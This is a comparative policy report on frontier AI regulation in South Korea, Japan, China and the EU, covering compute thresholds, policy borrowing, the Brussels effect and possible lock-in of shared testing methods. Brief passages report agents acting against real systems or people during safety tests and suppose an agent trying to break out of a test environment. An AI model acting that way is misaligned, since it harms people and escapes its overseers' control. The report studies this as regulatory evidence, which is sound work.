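A government that borrows directly from a foreign law often names that law in its drafting papers, or repeats a detail it could easily have chosen differently. Common sources produce similar wording in countries that took part in the same negotiations. If companies cause the resemblance, their conduct should become similar before the laws do, especially among companies that sell in Europe. Governments that respond separately should agree about the dangers but choose different remedies, and they should act more in response to accidents than to each other's laws.

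### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | The G7 publishes the Hiroshima code under Japan's presidency; a US executive order sets a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations |
| May 2024 | Companies accept the Seoul commitments |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act, with its threshold of 10^25 FLOP |
| September 2024 | TC260 issues China's first framework |
| December 2024 | South Korea's parliament passes the AI Basic Act |
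| May 2025 | Japan's parliament passes the AI Promotion Act |
| July 2025 | The EU publishes its Code |
| September to November 2025 | South Korea's ministry drafts the enforcement decree |
| January 2026 | The South Korean Act and decree take effect |

South Korea's statute cannot be a copy of the EU Code, because parliament passed it more than six months before the Code was finished. An early draft of the Code was public by November 2024, but the Korean statute has none of the features that the Code adds to the EU AI Act.

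Legislators could have drawn on both the AI Act and the Seoul commitments. Choi writes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that the law combines 19 bills from the 22nd National Assembly. That assembly's term began nine days after companies announced the Seoul commitments, so all 19 bills came later. A law made from so many bills is unlikely to have had one foreign model. APC complains that the bill went through only two meetings of the review subcommittee, so the debate may not have left much of a record.

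The EU's influence is easier to see outside the frontier rules. Andrews' *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation on the map*, an article for the privacy association IAPP, finds parallels in classifying AI by risk, human oversight, record-keeping and transparency. Those mostly concern high-impact and generative AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* also finds common elements, but describes South Korea's risk categories as simpler. South Korea cannot have copied the EU in combining national strategy, industrial promotion and regulation in one AI law, since ITIF says it was the first country to do so.

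The frontier rules also differ in what they regulate. Samwald and colleagues limit the Code's safety chapter to model providers and exclude AI systems, while South Korea's decree applies its compute threshold to systems. A drafter starting from the European text would have had to change the regulated unit from models to systems.

### Where South Korea's number came from

The decree is more likely than the statute to have borrowed from the Code, because the ministry drafted it after the Code came out. Officials presented their plans to the national AI committee on 8 September 2025, released drafts of the notices and guidelines on 17 September, and opened the formal consultation on 12 November.

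South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT explained the threshold in a press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The ministry said it had considered advances in AI technology and regulatory trends abroad, citing the American standard of 10^26 as an example of those trends. An annex lists the EU's figure of 10^25 beside California's 10^26 and notes that the EU, like South Korea, exempts AI used for national security.

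So the ministry knew both thresholds and chose the one that covers fewer models. That choice fits its stated focus on "promoting rather than regulating". It is also strong evidence of borrowing, since no scientific finding makes 10^26 the right threshold.

South Korea's ministry may have started from a different American text than the one in its annex. Its September draft already contained the threshold, but California's governor did not sign SB 53 until 29 September. The drafters could have taken the threshold from the unsigned bill, or from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which was no longer in force because President Trump had revoked it in January 2025.

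The borrowing was selective. The decree's other two conditions, on technology and risk, do not come from the European or Californian compute tests. The decree also contains no risk tiers, although the ministry had two months to study the Code before presenting its plans. That omission would be weak evidence by itself, but the officials were clearly reading European law and still adopted neither its compute threshold nor the Code's method.

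The later draft safety notice may contain another sign of copying, since its 24-hour and fifteen-day deadlines for incident reports also appear in California's law. However, 24 hours is a common deadline in cybersecurity rules, and without a statement from the ministry, the shared deadlines could easily be a coincidence.

### Drafting evidence in Japan and China

Japanese officials are also studying Western thresholds, and the working group on the AI Promotion Act has papers that compare them. The Cabinet Office says in the Second AI Basic Plan that Japan will take account of developments in countries that are ahead in using AI, but it doesn't name any. The comparison papers make some borrowing in next year's bill quite possible, but the present Act has no threshold that could have been borrowed.

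The evidence of copying in China is indirect. CAICT used OpenAI's safety framework as its example when it advised companies to set limits on frontier risk. A commentary from a centre at Fudan University traces how ChatGPT forced EU legislators to add general-purpose models to the proposed AI Act, which had dealt with specific uses. Chinese experts therefore study Western rules closely, but TC260 may not have used those rules when it wrote its framework.

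The compute threshold near 10^26 FLOP that the GCSP article attributes to TC260 doesn't settle whether the resemblance is copying either. Regulators like round powers of ten, and only two or three such numbers are near the scale of today's largest models, so regulators could choose the same one independently. A matching number is much weaker evidence without an explanation like the one South Korea's ministry gave for its choice.

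Studies of the AI Act's influence also offer little evidence of direct copying. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* identifies Peru as the main country whose laws echo the Act, and finds similar frameworks in preparation only in Canada and Brazil. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, concludes that the Act's influence abroad looks more like experimentation, in which countries try their own rules and learn from each other's results. South Korea's ministry took roughly this approach when it compared two foreign thresholds and added its own conditions.

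### How Western is the template?

Japan and South Korea helped produce the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments, so they are not simply copying the West when they follow either text. Naver published its promise to hold back some risky systems in June 2024, more than a year before the EU finished its Code.

The European Code built on this earlier work. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, call the Code the first major effort to turn high-level AI safety principles into enforceable measures. Some of its drafters had worked for the British government, which co-hosted the Seoul summit. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs included Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-founder of Britain's AI Safety Institute, and Alexander Zacherl, who joined the institute very early.

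Another vice-chair, Markus Anderljung, had studied the spread of European AI rules before the Code existed. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) argued that the EU might produce the first and most influential working definition of trustworthy AI, so a good design would matter worldwide. At least one drafter therefore knew that other countries might follow the text.

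Asian institutions can also influence how the Code works. The Code directs providers to consider information from bodies endorsed by the AI Office when they look for risks, and it gives the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as an example. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) lists Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but not China, as members of the network, which has since been renamed. If Japan's AISI found a new danger and the network published it, the Code could lead an American developer to test for it.

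"Western" is a fairer description of the template's central mechanism, capability thresholds. Anthropic published a policy with such thresholds and conditions for pausing in September 2023, a month before the Hiroshima code, and OpenAI followed in December. The Hiroshima code contains no thresholds. American companies developed them, and European regulators wrote the most detailed rules for them. Governments from several regions agreed on the vocabulary of assessing risks and sharing information. South Korea and Japan helped create that vocabulary, and it is mostly what they have adopted.

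### Responses to the same dangers

Common sources can't explain all of the resemblance, especially in China, which was not part of the G7 process. Some governments may have noticed the same problems independently. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of agents acting against real systems or people during tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the British institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

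China soon addressed this kind of accident through the guidance in Framework 3.0 in September, and Japan did so through the orders and penalties it proposed in November. Independent responses would produce this combination of similar concerns and different remedies.

The two governments did not act fully independently, though, because both probably learned of the danger from British and American reports. A country that builds no frontier models has few other ways to learn how they behave in tests. The 2026 accidents also cannot explain why TC260 was already warning about loss of control in 2024.

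### Can a developer comply only in Europe?

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules to companies and governments elsewhere. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, warns that people use the phrase for several things, including laws that already apply to foreign companies. A Japanese company that follows the AI Act because it sells in Europe is obeying the law. If it applies the same rules to products it sells only in Japan, the EU is influencing products its law doesn't cover.

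Schwab and colleagues report two opposing arguments about whether this will happen with AI. In an April 2026 article, Joel Christoph compares the AI Act with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt their storage, consent systems and the pipelines that process personal data. Running a weaker system for other countries would then have saved them nothing. Under the AI Act, a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents. Building the model is the expensive part, so it costs little to give European customers a full risk assessment and everyone else the legal minimum.

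M. V. Iradukunda, writing in October 2025 for the ILINA Program, argues that companies that sign the Code will follow it worldwide, because its safety measures act on the model itself and making a separate model for each market would cost too much.

Christoph and Iradukunda disagree less than they appear to, and neither argument applies to the whole template. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models because reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the model, which is the case Iradukunda has in mind. Christoph adds that European requirements will shape such models only if the EU specifies them early enough.

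| Element | Can a developer limit it to Europe? | Whose argument fits better |
|---|---|---|
| Test of which models the rules cover | Yes, it only decides where European duties apply | Christoph |
| Written safety framework | Yes, although running two sets of internal procedures would be awkward | Mostly Christoph |
| Evaluation for severe risks | No, the results describe the same model everywhere | Iradukunda |
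| Risk thresholds set in advance | Yes on paper, but the developer would know that it was ignoring its own limit elsewhere | Partly both |
| Mitigations tied to the thresholds, including not proceeding | Not if they change the model or stop its development; yes if they change only who can use it | Partly both |
| Disclosure to the public or a regulator | Yes | Christoph |
| Serious-incident reporting | Yes | Christoph |

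If a developer removes hacking material from the training data, as Moonshot did, every customer gets the altered model. But a filter that checks users' questions can run in only some countries. A developer could also decide that a finished model is too risky to sell under European rules and still release it in Seoul. The rule against proceeding therefore protects people outside Europe only if the developer stops building the model or withholds it everywhere.

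The Code's text gives Iradukunda some support. In the Code, Samwald and colleagues require light evaluations throughout a model's development, for example when training compute reaches a certain amount, and at that stage there is no separate European version to test. But providers must also consider the software around the model and the computing resources available when people use it, and both can differ between countries. The claim that every safety measure acts on the model alone is therefore too strong.

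Companies' responses to the AI Act so far include both changes to what users receive and new documents. According to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026), Anthropic will put an invisible watermark in the text that future Claude models generate, while OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data. Both companies are responding to the Act's transparency rules, so these examples don't show whether the Code's safety measures will spread.

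*How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. Only 13 percent had a formal AI governance framework, and 53 percent of those, or about 205 companies, cited the AI Act in their governance disclosures. Although 47 percent of the companies that cited the Act had headquarters outside the EU, that is only about 96 companies, or 3 percent of the sample.

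Asian companies appear to make up about 28 percent of that group, or roughly 27 companies. A company can also cite the Act without changing anything, and many probably cite it because it already applies to them. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, uses the same data to argue that separate governance systems may be too complex and risky for global companies. But it also notes that some American companies responded to earlier EU rules by redesigning only their European services.

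Market pressure explains similar conduct better than it explains similar laws. If Google tests a model to satisfy the EU, people in Japan benefit from any change it makes to the model, whether or not Japan has a law. The Japanese government might then see less need to legislate. But it would lack the test results, because Google would have to give them to the EU's AI Office but not to Japan.

In February 2026, Christoph proposed a way to share that evidence. The AI Office could ask every developer for a standard summary that identifies the version tested, the testers' access, their methods and the hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo could then decide whether the tests met Japan's standard without repeating them. Other countries would use European documents, but each would still decide how much risk to accept.

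### Sovereignty and separate designs

Christoph expects this approach to work best in countries that import AI. Governments that want their own AI industries, as all three Asian governments do, may prefer national rules and testing schemes, even expensive ones, because these build local expertise.

South Korea already had its ambitions in mind when it drafted the decree. In the ministry's November 2025 press release, Bae Kyung-hoon described the decree as a foundation for making the country one of the world's top three AI powers. The ministry also planned to help companies pay for AI verification, certification and impact assessments. A government with these aims has a reason to choose the higher of two foreign thresholds and to fund domestic testing.

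Concern about access to foreign models came later. In June 2026 the United States imposed an export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that Ha Jung-woo, the vice chairman of South Korea's presidential AI council, said in August that such controls could return at any time. Ha warned that unequal access to leading models "could cause gaps in national capabilities" and wanted South Korea to keep its ability to build frontier models.

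The export control can't explain the design of the Act or the decree, because both were already in force by then. Ha was also talking about building models, not regulating them. But building and regulating could become connected, because the government runs a national project to develop frontier-level models. If the project succeeds, one of the first domestic developers under Article 32 could be a company the state helped, and officials would have to decide how strictly to regulate it.

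Japan's "AI Sovereignty" is likewise mostly about technology. In the Second AI Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office warns against "excessive dependence on any particular country or company" and promises more autonomy in computing, data and models, especially for government, defence and critical infrastructure. The plan's main example is GENAI, an AI service for 180,000 government employees that should keep them from relying too heavily on one supplier or model.

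This policy doesn't require separate safety rules. Japan's government calls its version of sovereignty "open" and wants to work with like-minded countries and keep systems interoperable. If Japan wants to switch between American and domestic models, common tests would let officials compare them on the same terms. Sovereignty could therefore lead Japan towards shared evaluation methods even while it builds its own technology.

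In China, sovereignty is more closely tied to the rules themselves. Sheehan and Singer describe the TC260 framework as a way to show other countries a "Chinese approach", and the framework lists foreign control of chips and software as a safety risk. But any distinctively Chinese AI law is still only a plan, so the national design exists mainly in guidance and older content rules.

Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, warns that differing national rules may make companies hesitate to adopt new AI systems and may burden start-ups with few resources the most. These start-ups are often the domestic companies that a sovereignty policy is supposed to help. A large American developer can afford a compliance team for each country, but a Korean start-up that wants to sell in Tokyo and Brussels may not be able to.

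## Does the Asian record point to global lock-in?

So far, the Asian record doesn't point to global lock-in. Testing institutes in Japan, South Korea and the West increasingly use the same methods, which could become hard to change. But South Korea, Japan and China have each revised their main AI texts within the past year without waiting for other countries, and most of the remaining known faults have domestic causes.

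Survival alone doesn't show lock-in. For the template to be locked in globally, all of these would have to be true:

- several jurisdictions depend on the same elements
- changing an element in one place raises costs elsewhere
- governments leave known faults uncorrected because of those costs

### Where the regimes depend on one another

The strongest links are in testing. The network of safety institutes that the EU Code mentions is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members include Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. Members also test models together. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes an exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore,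 Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and South Korea and the EU took part. All five also joined a later exercise on testing agents, according to Britain's AI Security Institute.

In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide builds on a document from NIST, the American standards agency, refers readers to a testing kit from the Singapore government, and cites the EU Code's requirement that evaluations be valid and reproducible. An evaluator in Seoul who follows the guide therefore relies on American, Singaporean and European texts.

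National standards bodies are making similar connections. The Cabinet Office's Second AI Basic Plan commits Japan to AI standards work in a joint committee of ISO and the IEC, two international standards organisations. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an ISO/IEC standard for testing generative AI, based partly on its own AI Verify toolkit, according to w.media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026). South Korea's standards agency signed an agreement in June with four other national bodies, including those of the United Kingdom and Australia. The five bodies will work on concepts, testing methods and ways to check compliance before formal standards exist, according to SBS Star's *South Korea Partners with 4 Nations*.

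The clearest example of Asian rules depending on Western ones concerns high-impact AI rather than frontier models. The EU plans to publish a template for assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights. *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (Park, 2026) reports that South Korea's science ministry has said it will then revise its own guideline to make the two interoperable.

China's links are looser. In Framework 3.0, TC260 calls for countries to coordinate their AI rules and technical standards, but it names the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China founded, as a platform for this. Chinese researchers can use the methods in the network's guide, but they have no vote on its next version.

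Mutual recognition would create much stronger dependence. If South Korea accepted the EU's Model Report as proof of compliance with Article 32, a change to the European report would also change what the South Korean minister received. South Korea's Act lets companies meet their high-impact duties through equivalent measures, but the text of Article 32 that Park reproduces has no such clause. In Japan, Anthropic was still asking in November for a single evaluation that every country would accept.

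### What it costs to change a shared method

Suppose Japan's AISI decides that the scoring of a shared biological weapons test is too lenient and makes it stricter. Its new results would no longer be comparable with South Korea's unless South Korea adopted the new scoring or Japan scored each model both ways for a while. The change would take staff time and computing, but Japan wouldn't need anyone's permission to make it.

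Evaluators also have to replace their tests regularly. According to the network's guide, they should check whether a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models all score too highly for the results to distinguish them. Institutes that regularly replace saturated tests are less likely to get stuck with a bad one.

The guide also leaves out much of what frontier regulators need, including adversarial testing of safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and the interpretation of results. Two governments could follow it exactly, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model was safe to release.

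The greater danger, and the most plausible route to lock-in, is commercial. The network wrote the guide for third-party evaluators, who sell or provide tests to businesses and governments. Those who build their staff, software and reputations around automated tests may later resist methods that are slower or need more experts. The network warns that automated grading encourages people to measure whatever a machine can easily score. If a dangerous ability is hard to score automatically, institutes in several countries could miss it for the same reason. However, the guide is only a few months old and nobody has to follow it.

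New laws could strengthen lock-in. 김 reported in November that Australia is pursuing legislation to require risk assessments and incident reports, following the EU and several American states. As more countries write these duties into law, companies have more reason to keep their existing procedures, and anyone who wants a different approach has to persuade more legislatures.

### Why known faults persist

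South Korea's compute threshold is a good test of lock-in because critics identified its faults early. ITIF called it blunt in September 2025, while the decree was still a draft. The government nevertheless decided to finalise the decree largely as drafted, according to MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. Park, who sits on the national AI committee, argues that the 10^26 FLOP threshold needs rethinking because models now gain much of their ability from the compute they use while answering, which a training-compute threshold doesn't measure.

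The reasons for the delay were domestic. Park quotes the country's AI action plan, in which the committee criticised the Act's regulatory provisions for lacking clarity, enforceability and international consistency, among other things. The committee considered postponing the Act but settled for amending it after it took effect because of "practical constraints", including the need to consult parliament. A separate bill to delay the Act for three years had already failed for lack of support. No foreign government or shared standard prevented an earlier change, and the committee saw international consistency as a reason to change the law.

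Japan is correcting a known fault fairly quickly. The AI Promotion Act gave officials no way to make companies answer their inquiries, and the government outlined a binding amendment eighteen months after parliament passed the Act. Chinese officials admit they lack regular professional testing for several risks. That weakness persists because the country hasn't yet built the capacity, and more foreign cooperation would probably help.

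The EU has also kept its threshold of 10^25 FLOP despite criticism, but nothing suggests that the Asian regimes are preventing a change. South Korea chose a different threshold, Japan has none in law, and TC260 can revise its guidance at any time.

### How quickly each regime changes

South Korea's latest revision of the decree took about two months. The ministry published proposed changes on 21 May 2026 and took comments until 19 June, according to Shin & Kim. The government approved the revised decree on 14 July, as MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) reports, and it was due to take effect a week later. The changes concerned public purchasing and support for AI users and start-ups, so they show that the government can act quickly, but not that it wants to change the frontier rules.

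Parliament can also act quickly. It amended the Act on 30 December 2025, before most of it had taken effect. On 6 November 2026 the national AI committee decided that the government should generally amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) also reports that defence and security, which the Act excludes, will get separate legislation. This policy makes amendments more likely, but it also makes Article 32 the probable starting point for any new frontier rules.

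Japan replaced its first AI plan in less than seven months, and the Cabinet Office intends to revise the plan every year in principle. China has issued a new version of its framework every September since 2024.

Frequent revision doesn't rule out lock-in if the basic method stays the same. TC260 writes that version 3.0 continues the "core logic" of the earlier versions, which is to classify risks, match them with technical measures and add wider governance. Western developers show the same pattern. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the company's latest policy, counts four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. The policy is still built around capability levels that the company defines and relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The basic idea of this kind of policy, which METR introduced in 2023, has remained through many changes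 of detail.

But Asian governments have adopted only part of that method, since none of the three relies on thresholds that developers set for their own models. Like Western governments, all three get most of their evidence about a model from its developer. One practical reason is that the developer has the model first and knows it best.

Asian governments may come to rely less even on self-assessment. Japan wants AISI to test frontier models itself, Chinese officials want spot checks, and one South Korean bill would let the state designate dangerous models. The developers' own thresholds don't look locked in either. In 2026, four leading American companies weakened or dropped their promises to pause, which would have been much harder if regulators and customers had depended on those promises.

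### If compute proved a poor guide to danger

Suppose researchers find that training compute is a poor predictor of danger. They might find, for example, that a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's threshold and a twentieth of South Korea's, can help a novice make a pathogen, while many models trained with more compute cannot.

The EU could respond to this model without changing any text, because the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold. It could then change the threshold by delegated act. Removing compute from the AI Act would require the European Parliament and the Council of the EU to amend the statute. The Code would need fewer changes because its risk tiers already depend on what a model can do. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, the drafters of the safety chapter also asked for a way to make immediate emergency updates in rare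 cases.

South Korea would have the most to amend. The decree sets the threshold, but Article 32 itself applies the duties to systems above a certain level of cumulative training compute. The government could therefore change the threshold on its own, but it would need parliament to remove the compute test.

As a possible shortcut, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT could lower the threshold to 10^24 FLOP and rely on the decree's other conditions, state-of-the-art technology and broad, serious risk, to exclude harmless systems. This would take about two months if it followed the timetable of the 2026 revision. The risk condition would then decide most cases, so the ministry would need a much clearer way to apply it. The ministry would also have to revise its supporting documents. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the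 safety guidelines describe several ways to measure compute, including theoretical estimates and hardware logs.

Japan could avoid the problem by leaving compute out of its planned amendment, in line with one opinion in the working group's minutes. In China, TC260 could remove any compute figure from its grading principles in the next annual version. China's main binding rules depend on whether a service could influence public opinion, so they wouldn't need to change. The World Internet Conference's Chinese-led study already defines frontier AI by capability, without a fixed compute threshold.

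| Regime | What would have to change | Who could change it | Would another regime have to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The 10^25 FLOP figure; the presumption itself if compute is to go completely | The Commission for the figure; the Parliament and Council for the presumption | No |
| South Korea | The 10^26 FLOP figure; Article 32 if compute is to go completely | The government for the decree; parliament for the Act | No |
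| Japan | Nothing in the current Act; the planned bill if it includes compute | The government while drafting; parliament after the bill is submitted | No |
| China | Any compute figure in the framework | TC260, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China | No |

This is strong evidence against global lock-in, at least for compute. But replacing compute with tests of dangerous abilities could make the regimes more dependent on one another. A developer can calculate training compute once and give every government the same figure, while ability tests need good questions, expert graders and agreement on what a score means. Few countries can develop all of that alone. If all four regimes moved to these tests, the network's methods would matter much more than they do now.

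### Separate designs as experiments and insurance

When countries adopt different rules, governments can learn from one another, but only if the rules are used. Japan's voluntary system offers a useful example, because some companies declined to answer the government and officials concluded that they needed stronger powers. Other countries have learned much less from South Korea's frontier rules, because in January the South Korean government believed that no model met all the criteria.

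The compute threshold may not be the reason. Park cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that xAI's Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 3.8 × 10^26, both well above the threshold. These estimates are speculative, but if they are roughly right, either the government thought the models used less compute or the other conditions excluded them. Until the government explains which, other countries can't tell whether South Korea's combination of conditions works.

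Laws designed differently can also protect against a shared mistake. A small model that helps make pathogens would fall outside South Korea's current rule, but Japan's proposed test of abilities might cover it. If Japan's findings led the developer to fix the model for everyone, South Koreans would be safer too. This protection is limited because the developer might restrict the model only in Japan.

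Countries can also make the same mistake when they write their rules separately. Schwab and colleagues describe a comparison of incident rules in California and the EU by Gomez and colleagues (2026), which found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report. Schwab and colleagues found the same gaps across their own sample, which includes South Korea and Japan. If an agent tried to break out of a test environment and failed, its developer might not have to tell anyone, even if the same thing had happened at five other companies.

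Differing rules also make compliance harder for companies. If a serious cybersecurity breach affected a developer's users in Europe and South Korea, the developer would have five days to make a first report under the EU Code but only 24 hours under South Korea's draft notice. A large company could meet the earlier deadline easily enough, but its lawyers would also have to decide whether the breach met two different definitions of an incident.

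The more serious problem is that regulators can't compare their evidence. If South Korea and Japan measure different abilities, neither can tell whether the other's rules made models safer, and they lose the main benefit of trying different rules. It therefore makes sense for governments to share test methods and incident categories while deciding for themselves which models to cover and how much risk to accept. A mistake in a shared test could still spread, so institutes should keep some independent tests as a check.

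Agents are a good place to try this. Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) writes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* that the network plans to work next on evaluating them. TC260 has already written a long appendix on managing the risks of agents, and China is preparing a mandatory standard. Chinese institutes could run some of the network's tests without joining it or adopting any Western law. If they don't, regulators in China and the network's member countries could study the same agents but be unable to use each other's results.
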